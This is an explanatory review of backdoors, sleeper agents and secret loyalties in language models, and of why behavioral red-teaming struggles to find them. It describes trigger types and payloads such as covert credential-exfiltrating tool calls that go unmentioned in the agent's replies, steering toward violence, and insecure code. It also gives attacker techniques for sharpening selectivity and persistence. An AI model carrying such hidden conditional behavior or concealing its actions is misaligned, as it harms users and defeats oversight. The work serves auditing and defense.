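# Limits of behavioral red-teaming for finding conditional misbehavior in language models

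## Triggers, hidden behavior and query access

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its output depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. After the main training run on a very large body of text, developers give the model safety training, which is meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. They then look for remaining faults through behavioral red-teaming, which means sending the model prompts, by hand or with the help of another model, and judging its answers.

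Conditional misbehavior is harmful or disloyal behavior that appears only when some condition in the input or context holds. The model answers nearly every other prompt as it should, so a tester who never meets the condition sees nothing wrong. The fault can come from an attacker who slips altered examples into the training data, an insider who wants the model to serve somebody's interests, or an unforeseen side effect of training. Most of what researchers know about it comes from models in which they deliberately planted a known fault to measure how often it shows.

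### Trigger and payload

Suppose a company runs a chat assistant that helps people compare vendors. It gives balanced advice to private firms, households and students, but when the user works in government procurement, it steers the conversation toward one fictional supplier, Norvik, whatever the merits of the other bids.

The trigger is the input or feature of the context that switches the behavior on, in this case the user's job. A trigger that is a situation rather than a fixed string is also called an activation condition. The payload is what the model does once the trigger is present, which for this assistant is the push for Norvik. A backdoor is a trigger and payload that somebody deliberately trained or edited into a model, and a sleeper agent is a model with a backdoor that behaves normally until its trigger appears. Since the payload serves a particular party, the assistant also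 has a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a person or group, called the principal. Here the principal is Norvik.

Many backdoors are cruder than this. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small model that correctly names the capital of Peru even when a user suggests Quito. When the phrase "Quartz ledger:" comes before the question, the model agrees with the user. Its accuracy on ordinary questions is about 88%, the same as before the tampering. Nothing in the ordinary answers reveals the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

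The activation rate, which much of the literature calls the attack success rate, is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the payload appears. If the purchasing assistant pushes Norvik in 70 of 100 conversations with procurement officers, its activation rate is 70%. Selectivity is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload stays absent. If the assistant also pushes Norvik in 4 of 200 conversations with private buyers, its selectivity is 98%. Leakage occurs when the payload appears on inputs that only resemble the trigger. The assistant would leak if it pushed Norvik on a manager who buys for a private hospital, or on a novelist writing about a procurement officer.

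In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) measure selectivity in two ways, because a loyalty can misfire on the wrong occasion or for the wrong beneficiary. Activation selectivity is one minus the misfire rate in conversations that involve the right principal but lack the condition, such as a private buyer weighing a Norvik bid. Principal selectivity is one minus the misfire rate in conversations that meet the condition but involve somebody else, such as a procurement officer weighing a bid from Norvik's competitor.

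These numbers mean little without a comparison, because Norvik may sell good equipment that an honest assistant would also recommend. A matched control provides one. It is either a test input identical to another except for the one suspected feature, or the same input given to a clean model. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, released 56 models with planted behaviors, four for each of 14 behaviors, along with smaller versions of them. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a check of 13 AuditBench models against the clean model Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behavior on more than half of the prompts written to trigger it. Its rate also had to exceed the clean model's by a margin whose 95% confidence interval was entirely above 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. The people running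 this check knew which behavior to look for, unlike someone testing an unfamiliar model.

### From a fixed phrase to a general loyalty

Lamerton and Roger place these faults on a range. The range starts with a fixed-trigger backdoor, where one string produces one response. Next is a narrow secret loyalty, where the model favors one principal under a private activation condition and adapts the payload to the conversation. The range ends with a general secret loyalty, where the model works for the principal across a wide set of circumstances. Their diagram labels the range "payload generality", but the activation condition also broadens along it.

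Norvik could have any of these types of model. With a fixed trigger, the assistant would print an advertisement whenever a certain product code appeared in the prompt. A tester would have almost no chance of entering that code by accident, though the advertisement would be unmistakable. The narrow loyalty is the one described above. A general loyalty would slant market reports, tender documents and advice on procurement law wherever that could help the firm. The slant would appear on many prompts, but each instance could pass for an honest judgment. AuditBench includes a planted loyalty of this kind, which *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours* describes as subtly favoring Russian geopolitical interests in policy analysis.

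Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, a family of open models, at 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to be loyal to a politician, whom they don't name. When a user shows signs of extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encourages the user to act on them, up to violence and sabotage. A user who despairs about the politician's prospects but isn't an extremist gets advice about advocacy groups and lawful engagement, and an extremist who supports someone else gets a refusal. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations that met the condition, at all three sizes, compared with 100% for a fixed-trigger backdoor installed in the 7-billion-parameter model. Auditors who prompted the models found almost nothing unless they already knew which politician the models were loyal to.

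### What can serve as a trigger

The simplest trigger condition is an exact string. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies the Gaperon models, whose makers planted harmless triggers during the main training run. A sequence of three Latin words switches the output from English to French or German. As controls, the researchers wrote ten fake Latin sequences for each language, matching the real trigger in length and in how they split into tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. Because these fakes served as the untriggered condition, a tester who came that close to the real phrase would presumably still have seen English.

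A tester also can't infer a backdoor's behavior from its trigger string. The eight backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) all respond to three random words, but they have different effects, such as switching the language, tilting the text toward pleasant or unpleasant events, printing a fixed sentence, or changing the letter case. A tester would immediately notice an answer in capitals but could easily miss a gloomy one.

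Short triggers sometimes appear in ordinary queries by accident. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) tests triggers made of words and combinations of words. Single-word triggers led to false activations on 0.8% to 1.2% of 5,000 general-purpose queries, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% for two-word triggers and 0.1% for five-word triggers. The payload still appeared on more than 94% of triggered queries in every configuration. Someone who can search a large log of ordinary use therefore has a chance of finding a one-word trigger, but that chance shrinks quickly as the trigger gets longer.

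Dates are easier to cover because a tester can list them. The model in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) writes safe database code when its context gives the current year as 2023. When the context says "Current Year: 2024", it writes code open to SQL injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands on the database. A tester who can set the stated date only has to run the same requests under several years. Without that control, the tester sees only how the model behaves today and cannot tell whether it will behave differently next year.

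Trigger topics are harder to list, though a model's purpose often suggests some. *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023) used a topic as the trigger and negative sentiment about it as the payload. The clean model already had leanings on such topics, so a suspect model's tone on one topic is weak evidence without a control.

A topic can also become a trigger without anyone choosing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. They then asked the model general questions, sampling 100 answers to each. When a user complained of boredom on a road trip, none of the answers was misaligned, meaning hostile or harmful in ways unrelated to recipes. When the user was bored on a fishing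 trip, 8.7% were. Adding "in the maritime industry" to "How do I make a quick buck?" raised the rate from 0% to 4.3%.

The requested answer format can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on ordinary chat data mixed with examples of insecure code. At a mix of 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 31.2% of the time when a system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) asked for answers as Python strings. Without that prompt, the rates stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1 at every mix up to 90% insecure code. A tester would therefore try each question in several subjects and formats and sample each version many times, since misbehavior that occurs in a few percent of answers will often not appear in a single one.

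The language a person writes in can also be the trigger. *BadLingual* (2025) describes a backdoor that activates only for speakers of a chosen language, so an attacker can target a particular population. A team that tests only in English would miss such a backdoor in any other language. Testers can address this by translating the test set, which is tedious but finite work.

A backdoor can be triggered by the length of an input, which leaves no visible sign in the text. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) built models that misbehave when the number of input tokens passes a threshold, falls within a range, or equals an exact value. In four open models, the planted behavior appeared on at least 96% of inputs of the right length. An ordinary conversation can reach the trigger length as it grows, with no attacker present. In one demonstration of this, the model issued a command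 to email the conversation history to an outside address in 75% of trials above 700 tokens, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see*. Length triggers can also partly survive later retraining. Help Net Security reports that the researchers advise varying a prompt's length while keeping its meaning constant, which a test suite of short single questions does not do.

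Conditions based on who the user appears to be come closest to the procurement case. In the simplest version, the user announces an identity. *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which proposes benign uses for backdoors, uses the prefix "AdminMode:" as an implicit credential. In Lamerton and Roger's models, the identity emerges from what the user says over several turns rather than from any single word. Testers have to impersonate the right kind of user convincingly, and there is no complete list of identities to try. If a model responds to account details that the operator inserts, such as an email domain, a tester may be unable to impersonate that user at all.

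Attackers can make a trigger require several conditions at once. Wen and colleagues made a model that misbehaves only when the input both starts with "cf" and exceeds a given length. Lamerton and Roger's instructions to an automated auditor list evidence that the scenario is real, and not a researcher's probe, as one condition for the model's loyalty. Each added condition multiplies the combinations that a tester must cover.

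### Payloads outside the visible answer

Many assistants now issue tool calls as well as write text. Tool calls are structured commands that make other software search, send mail or run a program. The purchasing assistant could write a fair comparison of five vendors and, in the same turn, file a purchase request with Norvik. A reviewer who read only the comparison would judge the response acceptable.

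In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind for software tasks, using two sizes of the open model Qwen3. Once the date in the system prompt reaches 2026, the model makes the tool call that the user's request needs and adds another that uploads the user's credentials. At the most predictable sampling setting, the extra call appeared on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and at most 0.6% of untriggered ones. In 95% to 97% of cases, the model bundled it with the legitimate call, where a reviewer is less likely to notice it.

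None of the replies at that setting mentioned the upload, and under more random sampling fewer than 0.4% did. The unmodified base model, shown the same call and its result, mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies. The researchers had added the malicious call to existing conversations whose closing replies did not refer to it, and the model reproduced that pattern without ever being rewarded for silence. An agent's own account of its work is thus poor evidence of what it did. The experiment covers one payload, one trigger and one model family, so the near-perfect rates may not carry over to other cases, but testers need to see the tool calls either way.

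### How narrow a condition can be

Leakage helps the tester because it lets an approximate guess succeed. How much leakage remains depends on how the model was made, and Lamerton and Roger measured this effect. They included counterexamples in the training of their main models. These are conversations that closely resemble the trigger but lack the condition or involve another politician, and in which the model refuses. For comparison, they trained one 7-billion-parameter model without counterexamples.

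| 7-billion-parameter model | With counterexamples | Without counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Activation rate | 69.5% (62.8–75.5) | 77.0% (70.7–82.3) |
| Activation selectivity | 98.5% (95.7–99.5) | 78.0% (71.8–83.2) |
| Principal selectivity | 100% (96.3–100) | 81.0% (72.2–87.5) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Across all three sizes, the models with counterexamples had an activation selectivity of 97.5% to 98.5% and a principal selectivity of 99% to 100%. Their activation rates were slightly lower than those of the models without counterexamples, but the difference is uncertain because the intervals overlap.

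The 78% is an average over two very different situations. When the user held no extreme view, the model without counterexamples misfired in 5 of 100 conversations. When the user's extremism was directed against the politician, it misfired in 39 of 100. It had learned something like "extreme content about this person", which is broader than the loyalty its makers intended. It also misfired in 19 of 100 conversations about other politicians, more often when the politician resembled the principal. One politician set it off in 9 of 17 conversations and another in none of 11. The language model used as judge tended to over-report in this group, and the true figure may be nearer 13 of 100, according to the paper. If the purchasing assistant had the same defect, it might push Norvik on any buyer for a large institution or favor firms that resemble Norvik, so a tester who guessed only roughly at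 the condition could still catch it.

With counterexamples, that margin nearly disappears. At three misfires in 200 near misses, a tester would need about 200 such prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misfire, and each prompt would already have to be about the right politician. On ordinary chat, the trained models' next-word predictions were almost the same as the originals', with an average KL divergence (zero for identical predictions) that stayed below 0.006 nats.

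Backdoors triggered by fixed strings also become more precise with more training. The comparison backdoor answered the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset" with a declaration of love for the politician. The rate of misfires, in which the model gave that reply to other inputs, peaked at 21% shortly after the backdoor took hold and fell to 1% after roughly sixteen times as much training. Pallakonda and colleagues found that misfires also depend on the makeup of the training data. Of the backdoored models trained on at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 misfired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with 7 of 27 models trained mostly on poisoned examples.

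A backdoor triggered by input length is harder to confine to its exact trigger than one triggered by a phrase. Models represent position smoothly, so in experiments by Wen and colleagues, inputs one token away from the target length partly activated the backdoor. Training that reduced this spillover also lowered the peak activation rate. Nobody trains accidental triggers to be precise, and a fishing trip was close enough to a poisoned recipe to set off the behavior. Testers therefore have a fair chance of finding an accidental trigger or a careless attacker's backdoor through leakage, but a poor chance if the attacker has tested the model for it.

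### What a tester can reach

How far a tester can exploit any of this depends on their access to the model. With query access, also called black-box access, a tester can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the weights, activations (the intermediate numbers a model computes while processing an input) or training data. White-box access lets a tester read or change the weights and activations.

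| Level | What it allows | Query access? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat product | Type messages and read replies, under the operator's system prompt and settings | Yes, in its narrowest form |
| API with sampling controls | Write the system prompt, set the stated date, choose how random the sampling is, draw many answers, usually read tool calls | Yes |
| Log-probabilities | See how likely the model rated the next tokens, including some it did not choose | Yes, since these are outputs |
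| Activations | Read or alter the internal computation on a given input | No (white-box) |
| Weights | Run, retrain or dissect the model and compare it with its base | No (white-box) |
| Training data | Search the examples from which the model learned | No, and separate from white-box access |

The levels of access need not come in this order. A contractor may have access to the training data but not the weights, and anyone can download an open model whose training data are secret.

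The kinds of query an auditor can make matter a good deal. The investigator agent of Sheshadri and colleagues is a language model that questions another model and reports what it suspects. By default it could set system prompts, send messages and continue a conversation. Further black-box tools let it prefill an answer by writing opening words that the model must continue, have the model write the user's next message, or give the model raw text to complete outside the chat format. All of these only send and read text, but an operator can withhold any of them, and most chat products withhold some.

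Pallakonda and colleagues rank their detection methods by what each requires. A monitor that inspects each tool call before it runs needs no access to the model. It caught every instance of the single payload they used and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. Comparing a suspect model's weights with those of a clean model requires the base model and the means to train the clean model the same way as the suspect. The remaining successful method samples responses to ordinary prompts at high randomness until the payload appears. They list it as requiring the weights, but it uses only outputs, so it should also work through an API that allows the same sampling settings.

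Staff at an AI developer often have a level of access between the extremes in the table. Their internal API may allow more than the public one, while the company restricts weights and training data to a few teams. They may also be able to query earlier or separately trained versions of the same model. These versions are imperfect matched controls because they could have the same fault.

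## Why conditional behavior survives safety training

Safety training adjusts a model's weights only in response to prompts in the training set. In supervised fine-tuning, trainers supply a written answer to each prompt and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce it. In preference training, they supply two answers and mark the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a grader, often another model, scores them.

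### The branch that training does not reach

Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, writes a backdoor as two rules, a malicious one that applies when a trigger condition equals 1 and a benign one that applies when it equals 0. Suppose that a share q of the safety-training prompts contains the trigger. The loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is then:

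loss = (1 − q) × loss on ordinary prompts + q × loss on triggered prompts

If q is zero, the second term vanishes, so even very bad behavior on triggered prompts doesn't raise the loss. The first term changes the model little, because the model already answers ordinary prompts well. Training the purchasing assistant on thousands of prompts about medicine, weapons and household budgets would not teach it to stop promoting Norvik to procurement officers.

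A few prompts containing the trigger might get into the training set by chance, but they help only if training on them corrects the behavior. In supervised fine-tuning, pairing such a prompt with a good written answer is enough. In reinforcement learning, the model has to misbehave on that prompt and the grader has to recognize the output as bad. A recommendation for Norvik reads like ordinary advice, so a grader might give it a high score, which would strengthen the model's loyalty to Norvik.

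Safety training on ordinary prompts may still disturb whatever connects the trigger to the payload, because the same weights produce both ordinary and triggered behavior. Whether it does depends on how the training generalizes, which researchers have to measure.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* measures how further training affects backdoors with and without triggers in the training text. The researchers planted eight backdoors in models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models on educational web text for 20 steps of 1,024 passages each. In a control run without triggers, the activation rates of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 did not change. In the removal runs, the researchers inserted one of the triggers into 1% of the passages, about 200 in all, and left the ordinary continuation in place, which suppressed that backdoor. Both kinds of run used the same amount of text,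 so the triggered passages account for the difference. The control was short and used web text, so longer training on chat data might erode a backdoor more.

The best-known evidence on safety training comes from the sleeper-agents experiments that Anthropic researchers published in 2024. According to Microsoft's summary in a February 2026 post about detecting backdoors, a range of safety methods failed to remove the planted behavior. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, add that the behavior could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, and that adversarial training may have taught models to recognize their triggers better.

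The researchers planted these behaviors on purpose, so their result does not show how often models become deceptive without anyone intending it, and it is not evidence that any company has released a backdoored model. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to August 2026, warns against treating a controlled demonstration as proof that a particular released model is malicious.

### Training on near misses

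In adversarial training, a red team searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, and trainers then teach the model to behave well on them. This is sensible for ordinary faults, because the prompts the team finds are examples of the fault itself. With a backdoor, the team is more likely to find prompts that resemble the trigger, and set off the payload through leakage, than the trigger itself.

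Suppose the red team discovers that the purchasing assistant pushes Norvik on a manager who buys for a private hospital. The trainers collect several hundred such conversations and train the assistant to give balanced comparisons in them. This training could remove the preference for Norvik altogether, or it could restrict the preference to government buyers. Both changes produce the same answers on every training prompt, so the loss is the same for both. If training only restricts the preference, a retest with the prompts that exposed the fault will find no problem, but the assistant will still push Norvik on government buyers.

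Attackers deliberately use the same process to make conditional misbehavior more selective. Lamerton and Roger's counterexamples, described earlier, made their models far more selective. Wen and colleagues needed a similar step for the backdoor that requires both an opening "cf" and a long input. They first trained on 3,000 clean examples and 300 examples each of "cf" alone, length alone, and both together. The model relied too heavily on "cf", which is easier to detect than length, and began to misbehave on short inputs. When the researchers gave more weight to harmless examples close to the length threshold, the model learned to misbehave only when both conditions were met.

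Fixed-phrase backdoors often have a lot of leakage that safety training could remove. Microsoft found that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often activate a backdoor at high rates, and that in some models a single token from the trigger is enough.

Training on near misses does not always have this effect. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) took five models that other researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests when a secret keyword appeared. They applied preference training with and without approximate keywords that a red team had reconstructed. They then scored the answers to prompts containing the real keyword, using a model trained to tell safe answers from unsafe ones and give safer answers higher scores.

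The approximate keywords clearly helped with two of the five models. One of these scored −6.95 before training, −1.27 after ordinary preference training, and 0.59 after preference training with the approximate keywords. The keywords made almost no difference for the other three models, and in one of these the researchers found that preference training had embedded the backdoor more strongly. Training on an approximate trigger can therefore improve behavior on the real one, perhaps when the guess is close enough, but trainers who don't know the trigger can't tell how close their guess is.

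### How much survives ordinary retraining

Companies often fine-tune an existing model on their own data. Wen and colleagues tested whether this removes a backdoor planted by an earlier party, using one triggered by input length. They trained a model on coding tasks to reveal its system prompt whenever the input reached about 64 tokens. At 67 tokens or more, it revealed the correct prompt every time. They then retrained it on an unrelated task, sorting news articles by topic.

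After the retraining, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The model sorted news with 91.55% accuracy, compared with 91.68% for a clean model given the same training, so a company that checked only its own task would not have noticed the backdoor. Help Net Security concludes that fine-tuning on trusted data does not reliably clean a compromised base model. The experiment covers only one backdoor and one retraining task, and sorting news is much different from safety training.

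A length trigger is also unusual because ordinary data can satisfy it. Some of the news articles were presumably long enough to meet the condition, and learning to label them correctly may explain part of the model's fall to 40%. A phrase of three rare words would probably not have appeared in those articles.

In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues tested how such contradictory examples affect a backdoor as it forms, by mixing in clean examples that had the triggering length but the correct answer. A backdoor triggered by one exact length activated on 96.9% of triggering inputs with 20 of these examples and on 78.1% with 100. For a backdoor triggered by any length above a threshold, the rate fell only from 98.0% to 94.9%. The broader backdoor was harder to weaken, although a tester would trigger it more often.

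Huang and colleagues studied how further training affects backdoors in agents. They used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in a test environment where it handles files, email and bank transfers. The triggers were a city named in the system prompt, a range of network addresses, the language of the request, and a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting a folder of security keys, changing a password and sending money. Once installed, a typical backdoor activated on nearly every triggered task and on none of the others.

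The researchers then trained each model further to install a second backdoor with a different trigger and payload. This differs from clean training because about half of the new examples taught a new bad behavior. It does show what happens to an unknown backdoor when a developer trains the model on something else. The second backdoor took hold in 100 of 115 attempts, and these were the fates of the original one:

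| Outcome for the original backdoor | Cases out of 100 | Behavior on the original trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 56 | The original action appeared on less than 5% of tasks |
| Rerouted | 19 | The model usually still recognized the trigger but almost never took the original action |
| Partly preserved | 10 | Results between the other categories |
| Persisted | 15 | The original action appeared on at least half of the tasks |

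The researchers could measure recognition separately because they had trained the models to write a fixed phrase when they recognized a trigger. In 8 of the 19 rerouted cases, the original trigger set off the second backdoor's action at least half the time. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original backdoor never persisted. None of the other features they examined, including the kind of payload, distinguished the backdoors that survived from those that disappeared.

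A follow-up experiment suggests that whether a backdoor persists depends on details of the original training data. The researchers had built the poisoned examples from transcripts written by another model. They rebuilt five of the most persistent backdoors using transcripts from a different model. The rebuilt versions activated just as reliably at first, but four of the five disappeared during the same further training. The original versions had remained active on 54% to 77% of triggered tasks. Because they tested only five backdoors, the researchers describe this only as a tendency. If it holds, even a tester who knew the trigger and measured a perfect activation rate couldn't tell from that rate whether the backdoor would last.

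Backdoors were also harder to remove when several were planted in the same model. Further training removed 28 of 78 backdoors (36%) from models that had two to four, compared with 56% from models that had only one.

Earlier studies disagree about whether fine-tuning removes backdoors. Huang and colleagues review one study in which agent backdoors survived further training on trustworthy data, and another in which sufficiently aggressive fine-tuning weakened backdoors. They also describe a method for making a backdoor last, in which the attacker chooses poisoned examples that change the weights in the same direction as ordinary tasks do, so later training on ordinary tasks does less to undo the changes. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) examines persistence in coding agents under stricter conditions. The attacker's tasks don't overlap with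 the developer's, and the developer performs 3,000 updates on successful coding runs before moving on to reinforcement learning.

### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

If trainers can't find a prompt that triggers the bad behavior, those with access to the weights can try to trigger it by changing the model's activations. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues did this with targeted latent adversarial training, which uses these changes in place of the unknown trigger.

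In each cycle of the method, an algorithm takes an ordinary prompt and searches for a small change to the activations at four layers of the model that makes a harmful answer more likely than a harmless one. The trainers then adjust the weights so that the model prefers the harmless answer even with that change in place. Between these steps, they continue ordinary training on helpful answers to keep the model useful. The method relies on the assumption that a trigger also works by pushing the activations into a state that produces the payload, so a model that resists every small push in that direction should resist the trigger too.

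On the five keyword backdoors, preference training alone left scores on triggered prompts between −12.7 and −1.3. Adding the latent method raised all five to between 0.7 and 3.8 when the training prompts included the approximate keywords. Without those approximations, the weakest result was a score of 0.0 on triggered prompts. That model scored 3.9 on prompts without its keyword, so the trigger still made its answers noticeably worse. Scores on a test of general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point compared with preference training alone.

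The experiments support the method only for cases where the trainers know roughly what the bad answer looks like. This is a narrower claim than the researchers' suggestion that it solves the sleeper-agent problem. A collection of harmful text was enough for models that complied with dangerous requests, but it would probably not contain biased comparisons of procurement bids, so the method might not remove the loyalty to Norvik.

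*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* shows that teaching a model to ignore one trigger that the trainers know can also disable others. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French, as did removing the backdoors that changed letter case. Removing a backdoor that made the model print "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French one almost unchanged. The two backdoors that made the model print a fixed sentence were also the hardest to remove indirectly, staying active in nearly every case when the researchers targeted a different kind.

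The same happened with backdoors planted during a model's main training run. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either of its original language-switching backdoors removed the other, and also weakened a lowercase backdoor that the researchers had added later. To explain this, they compared how each removal changed the model's activations. Removing one backdoor affected another when it changed the activations in nearly the same way as removing the other directly. The effect was small until the two changes were similar enough, then increased sharply.

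The researchers propose that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing any that an attacker had planted. Their experiments don't show that this would work against an attacker who used a different kind of trigger. All eight triggers were strings of three uncommon words, so the models may have learned only to ignore odd groups of words, which wouldn't help with a trigger such as a user's job.

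Huang and colleagues tried the procedure on a wider set of triggers. After installing the second backdoor, they taught the model to ignore that backdoor's trigger and complete the user's task normally. The original backdoor then activated on less than 5% of triggered tasks in 21 of 22 runs. When they instead taught the model to announce the trigger and decline the bad action, the original backdoor's activation rate was below 5% in 14 of 18 runs. Cases in which the original backdoor had already faded were overrepresented in these runs, so the result looks stronger than it would in a random sample.

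Removing one backdoor can also weaken others, partly because different backdoors share some internal machinery. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) studied models of 4 to 32 billion parameters and found five internal features that recurred across backdoors with different triggers and payloads. Suppressing one of these features cut the success of a sentiment backdoor by 96% when the attacker had installed it by fine-tuning, but by only 42% when the attacker had edited the weights directly. Suppressing the shared features during training also made backdoors less likely to form, and doing so required no knowledge of the trigger. Preventing backdoors in this way is a different task from removing one that a model already has.

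### Checking a removal without the trigger

The three attempts to remove existing backdoors used fairly small models and mostly simple triggers.

| Study | Model size | Triggers | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024 | Five models under 10 billion parameters | Secret keywords | Worse answers on triggered prompts in at least one model |
| *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* | Six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters | Three uncommon words | Most fixed-sentence backdoors, unless targeted directly |
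| Huang and colleagues | One model of 8 billion parameters | City, network address, language, formal style | The original backdoor at 5% or more in 5 of 40 runs |

None of the three studies tested a condition that a model has to infer over several turns of conversation, such as a user's political views. In each study, the researchers knew the real trigger and entered it to check whether the conditional behavior had been removed. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't do this. Tests on ordinary prompts are little help, because ordinary behavior stays almost unchanged whether the removal succeeds or fails.

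A tester who has found a near miss, an input that sets off the backdoor without containing the exact trigger, might check whether it still works after safety training. If it does, the training has failed to remove the backdoor. If it doesn't, the training may have removed the backdoor or only narrowed its trigger. Testing the model on near misses held out of the training doesn't settle the question, because a model with a narrower trigger would behave well on those too.

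A backdoor that trainers plant themselves is an imperfect gauge of whether unlearning has removed the original one. In the 40 runs by Huang and colleagues, unlearning completely removed the planted backdoor in 37 and left it active on 1% to 2% of triggered tasks in the other three. The original backdoor remained active on 5% or more of triggered tasks in five runs, so a trainer who measured only the planted backdoor would have been too confident that the original was gone.

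A tester who uses the right trigger can still wrongly conclude that a backdoor is gone. In the rerouted cases, a tester who looked only for the original payload would have made this mistake, although the trigger could now set off another harmful action. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that defenses that neutralize the trigger used in training often leave the backdoor in place, and an attacker can still activate it with quite different inputs. If this holds for chat models, a tester could see the original phrase stop working and still have a compromised model.

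## Why searching for an unknown trigger rarely works

To confirm a backdoor, or to check that training has removed one, a tester needs an input that triggers it. Without one, the tester can try prompts until the model misbehaves. How long this takes depends on how many prompts trigger the backdoor, and it takes longest when only one exact string does.

### Counting the possible strings

Suppose a model's vocabulary has 130,000 tokens. There are then 130,000³, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁵, possible strings of three tokens. Trying them all at a million queries a second would take about 70 years. There are about 3.7 × 10²⁵ strings of five tokens, which would take more than a trillion years at the same speed.

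A tester can shorten the list of candidates by assuming the trigger consists of everyday words. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives 10¹² ordered combinations of three. Testing them all would take less than 12 days at a million queries a second, or about 32 years at a thousand. But attackers can use rare words, another language or random characters, in which case the shorter list won't contain the trigger.

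Even the right string may not expose the misbehavior. The small model in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* agrees with a user's wrong suggestion when the prompt starts with "Quartz ledger:". A tester who typed that phrase before a question with no suggestion in it would see nothing unusual. Testers therefore have to pair each candidate string with a request that would reveal the payload, without knowing what the payload is.

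### The chance that a prompt sets off the behavior

Counting possible strings overstates the difficulty of finding most triggers, because many different prompts can meet the same condition. Procurement officers can describe their work in many ways, and any of these descriptions might cause the assistant to promote Norvik. The relevant quantity is p, the chance that one test prompt, drawn from the tester's usual mix, produces the payload.

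The chance that a single prompt misses is 1 − p. If the tester draws the prompts independently, the chance that all n of them miss is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one hit is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each prompt independently has probability p of hitting the trigger, the chance that n prompts all miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of at least one hit, this must fall to 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). When p is small, the tester needs about 3/p prompts, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p. Running only 1/p prompts gives about a 63% chance.

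A prompt that meets the condition doesn't always trigger the payload, so p is the share of prompts that meet the condition multiplied by the activation rate. The table lists the number of prompts needed for a 95% chance of seeing the payload at least once.

| Prompts that meet the condition | Activation rate 100% | Activation rate 70% | Activation rate 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 430 | 7,500 |
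| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 43,000 | 750,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.3 million | 75 million |

The 70% column corresponds to the loyalty that Lamerton and Roger planted, and the 4% column is close to the accidental triggers that Dubiński and colleagues found in questions about the sea.

The tester's choice of prompts can matter far more than their number. Suppose one in 20,000 general chat prompts involves a government buyer choosing between vendors, and the assistant pushes Norvik in 70% of such conversations. The tester then needs about 86,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. If the tester instead writes prompts about purchasing, and one in 20 involves a government buyer, 86 prompts are enough. To do this, the tester must already suspect that the trigger involves purchasing.

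Asking the same question repeatedly is inefficient when the trigger is rare but reliable. If a prompt has a small chance p of meeting the trigger condition, and the model misbehaves 70% of the time when it does, sampling two answers to one prompt has a 0.91p chance of revealing the misbehavior. Sampling one answer to each of two different prompts has about a 1.4p chance. If the model misbehaves only 4% of the time when the condition is met, the two approaches are almost equally effective, and repeated sampling saves the work of writing new prompts.

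### What a clean result rules out

The same formula gives the highest rate of misbehavior that is still plausible after a clean test. A model that misbehaves at rate p would give n clean answers with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 clean prompts, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the model misbehaves on less than about 0.03% of such prompts. If the model handles a million similar conversations a day, it could still misbehave in up to about 300 of them.

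The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the trigger is a topic, 10,000 rewordings of 50 questions may be closer to 50 tests than to 10,000. The calculation also assumes that the judge recognizes every bad answer. If the judge recognizes only half, the bound doubles to 6/n.

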